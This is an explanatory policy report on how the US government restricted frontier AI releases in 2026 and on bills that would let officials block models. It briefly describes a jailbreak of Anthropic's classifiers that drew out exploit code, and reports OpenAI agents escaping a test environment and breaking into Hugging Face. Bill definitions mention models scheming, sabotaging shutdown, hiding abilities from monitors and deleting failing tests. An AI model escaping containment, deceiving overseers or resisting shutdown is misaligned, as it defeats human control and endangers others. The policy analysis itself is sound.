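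Trump was due to sign an order later that month but postponed the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, played a key role in lobbying against the order. Less than two weeks later, Trump signed an order on the same subject, as AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* reports, and Sacks praised the new order.

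### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June, Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies sixty days to create a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what test result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The category therefore does not depend on training compute, and developers cannot look up the threshold in any public document. It also leaves out other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

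Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. The developer can then give officials access to the model for up to thirty days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get it early.

The thirty days come before the developer shares the model with those other partners, though many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer gives the government access on 1 September, its partners might receive the model on 1 October. The order sets no date for public access to replace the partners' exclusive access, so the company decides when that happens, unless officials ask it to wait.

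Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Sacks said that the order "expressly forbids" new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), but the clause is narrower. It rules out using Section 3 as the basis for a licence, but does not stop a department from using its powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

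The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. It says a dangerous model could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also warns that a government collection of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

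### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* carries Bloomberg's account of a copy of the letter, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

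Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, sharing the technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so the directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, by which it can tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item without writing a general rule, and the letter bound no other developer. Applying export controls to a model was new, and lawyers disagree about whether it was lawful.

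The directive did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed online. The worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's decision, but the government had left it few other ways to comply. With a few days' notice, the company might have kept some American customers connected.

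### Was the danger real?

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

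Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it named could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, restricting Fable 5 would not have kept this particular help from foreign attackers, because they could already get it from other models.

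Officials still had reason to worry because the two models are the same underneath, and only the safeguards kept the public from using the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for its partners. A gap in those safeguards might have led to something serious the following week, even if it had exposed only something minor on Friday.

Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, to create a margin around the dangerous ones. A narrow trick may get a request in this margin past the classifiers without unlocking anything harmful. Anthropic replied that the Amazon method did only this, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It admitted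 that somebody probably would eventually.

The public cannot settle the dispute, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration complained that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Hoefer adds that at least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak.

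The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Decoder considers this dispute a likely factor in the directive but offers no direct evidence. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like any other developer.

### How Anthropic got its models back

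Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on the Monday after the shutdown. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested those models against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what the company had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

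In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* quotes Anthropic describing the approved organisations as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed under the full restriction. That makes some sense if officials were mainly concerned about who could use the model, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the public.

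The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been on sale for three days before the shutdown, which lasted more than two weeks. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the department imposed the controls, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

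The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to let officials test the safeguards as well as the models, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also promised staff and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with federal testers for nearly two years. But the company made these promises while negotiating the return of its main product, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary.

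### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a limited release, The Information reported. Altman wrote in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their agreement did not settle the matter, because after OpenAI told senior officials about its plan for a limited release, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. Unlike an applicant to the FDA, OpenAI did not have a single known agency to decide its case.

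The preview began on 26 June with around twenty organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI announced that it had given the government their names and planned a general release in the coming weeks. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The company was still clearly unhappy. Altman wrote publicly that it had been planning an open launch that day. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, cyberdefenders and others.

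On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this report as proof that companies now needed government approval.

Delaying GPT-5.6 probably did less damage than shutting down Fable 5, because nobody outside a few test groups relied on GPT-5.6 yet. Anthropic's customers lost a product they had just started using, without warning, on a Friday evening. An authority that has doubts about a model therefore does less harm by raising them before the launch. Officials could have done so with Fable 5. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test the model's safeguards, and The Information reported that officials raised no objection when the company announced the release.

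### The unpublished framework

The sixty days ended on 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that two days later an official confirmed the administration had finished the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

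The government has good reason to keep the NSA's test secret, since attackers could learn from it which abilities the government fears most. That reason does not explain why the public cannot know which officials review a model, how long they may take, or what a developer should do if it disagrees.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. A large developer that has read the framework can plan its launch around it, while a smaller one may not learn that its model is covered until an official calls. The problem is worse for open-weight models because a developer cannot release one to twenty approved customers first and then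 expand access.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a developer in the scheme could also share its model with foreign governments. That last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch. The White House had apparently still not published the framework by early December.

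### The White House accord

In the autumn the administration put more emphasis on self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

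The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- technical and organisational controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unauthorised access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

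None of these commitments makes a release depend on passing an audit. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document has no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what auditors must test. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The commitments may be weakly enforceable by law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a company that publicly made these promises and broke them. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes the flexible approach but complains that companies still do not know when the government may intervene, or with what powers.

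On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about the start of February 2027). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the force's first meeting, in late October, was to consider how existing laws could apply to AI. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is already investigating several AI companies, is one of the force's vice chairs. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report to it informally. Critics feared this would make technical findings more political.

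Members of the Force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* says the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It is not yet clear whether the public will see the auditors' findings.

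### Licensing or cooperation?

Critics on both left and right say the United States now has, in effect, a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, which leans towards the Democrats, argues that the steps together created one, though no single step did. It says OpenAI agreed to the government's request because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who once worked in Trump's White House, similarly wrote of an involuntary approval regime.

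The Center is particularly worried about favouritism. It imagines officials letting one political party use a powerful new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", while the other party waits. It also imagines them holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but says the public might not find out if it did.

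The administration says that it is cooperating with companies and using powers it already had. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, the framework is voluntary, and the directive applied to one company under existing export law. A White House spokesperson told The Information that the administration was working with the leading developers on "shared approaches". The accord is a one-page promise with no penalties. This fits the administration's account better than the critics', since a government that wanted to license every model would probably have demanded more.

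Both accounts are partly right. The administration is right that no rule required OpenAI to get approval, but its critics are describing the choice a developer faces in practice. The Commerce Secretary had shown that he could take a competitor's product off the market in an evening, and he was now asking OpenAI by phone to wait. Few companies would have launched anyway, so the review worked as approval, at least for GPT-5.6.

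It is less certain that the government has built a lasting system. The two interventions came within two weeks of each other, before the framework existed, and both concerned hacking. Since then, officials may have followed more regular procedures or asked for less. Hoefer warns that individual decisions like these can build up into something like a rule before anyone sets out to write one. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how far this has happened.

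### Speed, criteria and appeal

The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, and within hours the model was in effect unavailable worldwide. An agency with a formal procedure would have needed longer to collect evidence and hear the company's side. The time saved would have been valuable if the Amazon method had given attackers a serious new weapon. The restriction worked only because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled and obeyed at once. A similar letter to the developer of an open-weight model would have come too late to recover copies that people had already downloaded.

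The restrictions also ended quickly, after eighteen days for Fable 5 and twelve for GPT-5.6. A full certification procedure like the one *Certified Safe* proposes would run alongside months of training. But these short delays depended on a few senior officials giving two companies their personal attention, and they could hardly do the same for dozens of models a year. The delays also harmed security, because organisations that used the models to find and repair flaws lost access to them. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

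The lack of criteria did more damage than the delays. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it.

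Anthropic's evidence indicates that weaker models could do the same work, so the Amazon method would score low on the first point. It would probably score low on the second, since it unlocked one kind of task. It might score higher on the third and fourth, because asking a model to fix faulty code takes little skill and many people would think of it. Even with the scale, somebody would have had to choose how much weight each point deserved and what total justified a shutdown, and a company has an obvious interest in setting that total high. But officials and developers would at least have been arguing about the same questions.

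Anthropic also had no obvious way to appeal. Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence, but not what would persuade the department to grant one. He imposed the restriction, decided when to relax it and kept the right to reimpose it. The company got its models back by negotiating with the department that had restricted them, and made concessions to the government along the way. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

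OpenAI had even less to appeal against than Anthropic, because it had agreed to a request. Anthropic had received a signed and dated letter with a legal citation, and members of Congress could ask what it was based on.

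## Which proposals would let the US government block a release?

In June 2026 federal officials held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 with a letter and a telephone call. Several proposals would write such a power into law. They differ mainly in whether developers must go through a government procedure before every release or an official must step in to stop a particular model.

### From a licence to compulsory testing

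In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These companies would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling their data and reporting harmful incidents. The senators' outline, about a page long, did not specify what a model had to do to pass, how long a decision could take or how a company could appeal.

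The two senators' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is a full bill, but it would require less. It covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system or publish the weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

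The department would test for loss of control, for use as a weapon by a foreign adversary and for "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators. It would then send the developer a report. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did very badly could still release it the next day, as long as the developer had taken part in the testing and supplied everything the department wanted. But the bill also sets no deadline for the tests and does not define when a developer has finished taking part, so a slow department might delay a release without deciding to block it.

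Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blogger's commentary on the bill, calls it a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly turn into active regulation, and notes that it provides no new money. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the sponsors seem to want something more permanent. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a lasting system to Congress, including licensing requirements. It would also have to prepare options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

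### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let developers release a model without permission, but they would have to publish a report on it by launch day. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a private inspector, called an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department.

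Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Section 8 applies to any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, even one with no revenue.

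The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a chance of disaster. On a literal reading, the Secretary would have to show that the chance exists now, not that the disaster is close, though a court might well require more.

Suppose the Secretary served an order on 1 March. He would normally have to warn the developer first and let it fix the problem, but he could skip this step if he explained in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would be provisional, and the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have thirty days to hold the hearing and decide. He would have to share the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse by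 15 April. To keep the model offline after that, he would need a final order with written reasons. It would last ninety days, and he could renew it by making a fresh finding each time.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Until then, a court could suspend the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Fable 5 was offline for eighteen days, so a similar shutdown under this bill could begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June, because the order would have had to state its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger.

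The bill is less clear about Anthropic's main defence, which was that other models could do the same things. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. A lawyer for the government could argue that the existence of eight equally capable models does not help Anthropic's defence. Anthropic's lawyer could answer that the clause on weapons also exempts help that is "publicly available", and that this covers help from eight models on public sale.

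### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down altogether. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after a "covered incident". The Secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

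A covered incident must already have happened. One kind is unintended behaviour by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Others are sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down and concealing a system's abilities from a monitoring mechanism. The list also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This could cover minor events, such as a programming agent deleting a failing test instead of repairing the code. But the order must be proportionate to the incident, so a shutdown would be hard to justify in that case.

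The bill applies to systems built with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It covers only companies that offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill is therefore poorly suited to blocking a first release, since an unreleased model has no customers and may not have caused any incident. It may also not cover a developer that only publishes weights. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule every year, so the limits could rise or fall.

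Lieu has cited recent attacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Yet the bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could cover this attack because the agents were being evaluated. Homeland Security could reply that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The sponsors could resolve the question by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

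| | AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Companies offering systems built with over $100 million of computing power, with at least $500 million a year in revenue from them |
| What the government must show | The developer did not take part in testing or withheld material | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has happened |
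| Who decides | Energy Secretary runs the tests | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Time limits | None for the tests | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable | None for the order |
| Appeal | No procedure in the bill | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; court review after a final order | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days; appeals court within 60 days of the order |
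| Maximum or minimum penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful breach | Up to $20 million a day |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a petition does not suspend the order, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. A company can then reach a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, where it might have to wait more than six weeks.

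### What Anthropic and Demis Hassabis propose

Anthropic published its own plan on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted its models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a roadmap from transparency and independent evaluation to government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Quartz (2026) reports that testing would be compulsory above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two bills that count operations. Coin Insider reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It quotes Amodei, who compares models to aircraft and writes that the release of those that fail "should be blocked or reversed". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's global revenue.

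This comes closer to an approval regime than any other 2026 proposal, because it combines compulsory tests with a power to act on the results. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would limit that power to dangers on the same scale as those in the FRONTIER Act.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body run partly by the industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to thirty days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The arrangement could become formal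 once the tests had proved reliable. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*. It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body based on FINRA. Fortune (2026) says the SEC would oversee the new body. The CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, thinks this arrangement could be reasonable but says that deciding which test results should keep a model off the market is harder than choosing the institution.

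FINRA has power because a firm generally cannot sell investments to the public without joining it, and FINRA can expel members. An AI body could only advise unless a law made membership compulsory in the same way. FINRA also mainly supervises firms and their staff, whereas Hassabis's body would have to judge each new model. FINRA is therefore a better precedent for funding and supervising such a body than for testing models.

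### Stopping a model and granting permission

A developer that needs permission to release a model has to make the case for it, and the model stays off the market until an official approves it. If the official can only halt a model, it stays on the market until he acts, and the government has to make the case against it. The same weak evidence could therefore keep a model off the market under a permission rule but not under a power to halt.

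Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 40 models in a year and one of them is dangerous. A thirty-day approval process delays all 40 and, if the tests work, keeps the dangerous one from the public. A power to halt a model after release doesn't delay the 39 safe models, but the dangerous one remains available until somebody discovers the problem and persuades the official to act. If that takes twenty days, attackers can use the model for that long, and they can keep using it after the halt if the developer has published the weights.

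The two systems also put different pressures on officials. Refusing permission disappoints customers who have never used the product, while halting a popular model takes away something people rely on. Drug regulators have often faced criticism for being too cautious, but an official with an emergency power might wait too long to use it, particularly if hospitals or banks depend on the model.

An order under the FRONTIER Act could stop a model while it was still in development, but only if the Commerce Secretary knew about the danger. The published report may not arrive until launch day, but large developers would also send summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months, and the private inspectors would report at least twice a year. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

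The Secretary's power to stop a model under section 8 has no delayed start, but inspections might not begin until a year after the department licensed its first inspector. He could therefore have that power long before he had a regular way of learning which model to stop. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of private inspection, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked for changes.

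The Blumenthal-Hawley bill has the opposite weakness: officials would test every covered model but could not act on what they found. Its tests and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would complement each other fairly well. Officials would depend less on companies and their inspectors for evidence, although this would still not be a full approval regime because a model would not need a favourable decision before release.

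### Would the largest companies control the regulator?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all broadly favour outside testing and a body that can limit access to dangerous models. Some smaller competitors are suspicious of this agreement among the heads of three leading companies. When Anthropic published its plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would face new accusations of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance.

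The bills place most duties on large companies. The FRONTIER Act requires inspectors only for the largest developers, and the AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider the burden on small businesses. This addresses the complaint about cost, but it does not stop large companies from influencing the people who inspect them.

The FRONTIER Act would make inspectors disclose where their money comes from and prove their independence from the AI industry. The department would have to revoke an inspector's licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the inspector had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether inspectors were independent. However, each developer would still choose and pay its own inspector. Inspectors would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes,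 so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent to poor inspections.

Fortune reports that Hassabis would put independent experts and people from the open-source community on the board of the body he proposes. They would presumably sit alongside company representatives, and would not necessarily have a majority.

Developers of open-weight models also worry that an official might prefer to prevent their release, because no emergency order could recall the models afterwards. Lau and colleagues report that more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July arguing that restrictions on open-weight models would concentrate power among a few developers. Amodei replied that he does not support a categorical ban but wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The same tests would still put open-weight models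 at a disadvantage, because an official who is unsure about a model can more readily approve it if its developer can switch it off.

### Could officials favour a political ally?

The Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security are political appointees. Either could use an emergency power against a company that had offended the president, or decline to use it against a friendly company whose model posed a similar danger.

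The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed safeguards against this. The Secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days, publish final orders with redactions, and lift an order once the developer met its stated conditions. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over a restriction imposed any other way.

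These safeguards have gaps. The duty to publish does not cover provisional orders, which could be the only orders in a short dispute. The Secretary must consult his department's under secretary for AI security but can overrule her. He must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if he has already published methods for one, so he can avoid that duty by not publishing any. An order can also restrict particular people's access to a model, which could keep out suspected attackers but would also let the Secretary favour some customers over others.

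The clause on exclusive powers might not have prevented either of the actions in June. Officials could describe a restriction as ordinary export control and avoid mentioning catastrophe. The bill also makes improper restrictions unenforceable, but that may not help against a telephone request like the one to OpenAI, which was never enforceable. A White House official later said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Lau and colleagues, but a company that feared the government would still have reason to wait.

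The AI Kill Switch Act limits officials' discretion by requiring an incident rather than a prediction, but its broad definition of lost control weakens that limit. It also requires a report to Congress on each order. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act gives officials less power to abuse because they cannot refuse a release, and the Energy Secretary cannot change which systems it covers without a vote of Congress. Its main weakness against favouritism is that it sets no deadlines, so the department could test one company's model quickly and keep asking another for more documents.

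### Would the United States fall behind?

Critics of a blocking power also fear that American companies would lose customers and time to competitors abroad, especially in China. The bills mostly address this by limiting delays. The FRONTIER Act lets developers launch without waiting, makes orders expire, and lets the department raise its thresholds as computing becomes cheaper, but not lower them. The ban on lowering thresholds protects new companies from gradually expanding regulation, but Congress would have to amend the law if cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous.

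The bill also requires inspectors to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. But the test for an emergency order covers only the risk, so the Secretary would not have to consider benefits such as how many companies were using the model to repair their software. The AI Kill Switch Act does require Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It also suggests milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version, which would have helped Anthropic's customers in June.

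In return, the FRONTIER Act would give developers one national set of rules on catastrophic risk in place of many state rules. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A single set of rules would cost less to follow, but states would be less able to act if a Commerce Secretary chose not to use his powers.

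### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November did not end any of these bills, because the current Congress sits until 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped that month for a hearing in November and said the parts of his wider AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December. The Senate would then have only a few weeks to act. Lieu wanted the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, to pass on the same timetable. The Blumenthal-Hawley bill was referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. All three bills will probably have to be reintroduced in 2027.

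Anthropic's plan has become a draft bill for members of Congress to consider. Hassabis wanted his standards body to be working before the end of 2026, but the White House accord in September did not create one.

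## What legal authority does a government need to block a release?

A US official can stop a company from releasing a model only if a law gives the government that power and the official uses it without violating anyone's constitutional rights. Even if Congress authorised a ban on chatbots that criticise the president, courts would strike it down as censorship. Officials who banned a chatbot that could help people make nerve gas might still lose in court, because Congress had never given them the power to ban it.

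### Finding the power in a statute

The president can direct federal agencies but generally cannot impose new duties on private companies unless the Constitution or a statute lets him. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute, and predicts that courts would immediately stop a compulsory licensing system without a plausible statutory basis. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, which the president probably had no power to impose.

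An agency might look for the power to block a release in an older statute with broad wording. The "major questions doctrine" makes this difficult, because it requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power stations when it tried to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that this phrase was too general to authorise such a large change. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

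Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that requiring approval of AI models would raise a major question, and they find no existing agency with the power to require it. They consider the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies towards national defence and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. The Act might support compulsory reports, but they doubt it could support a ban on publishing model weights, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them.

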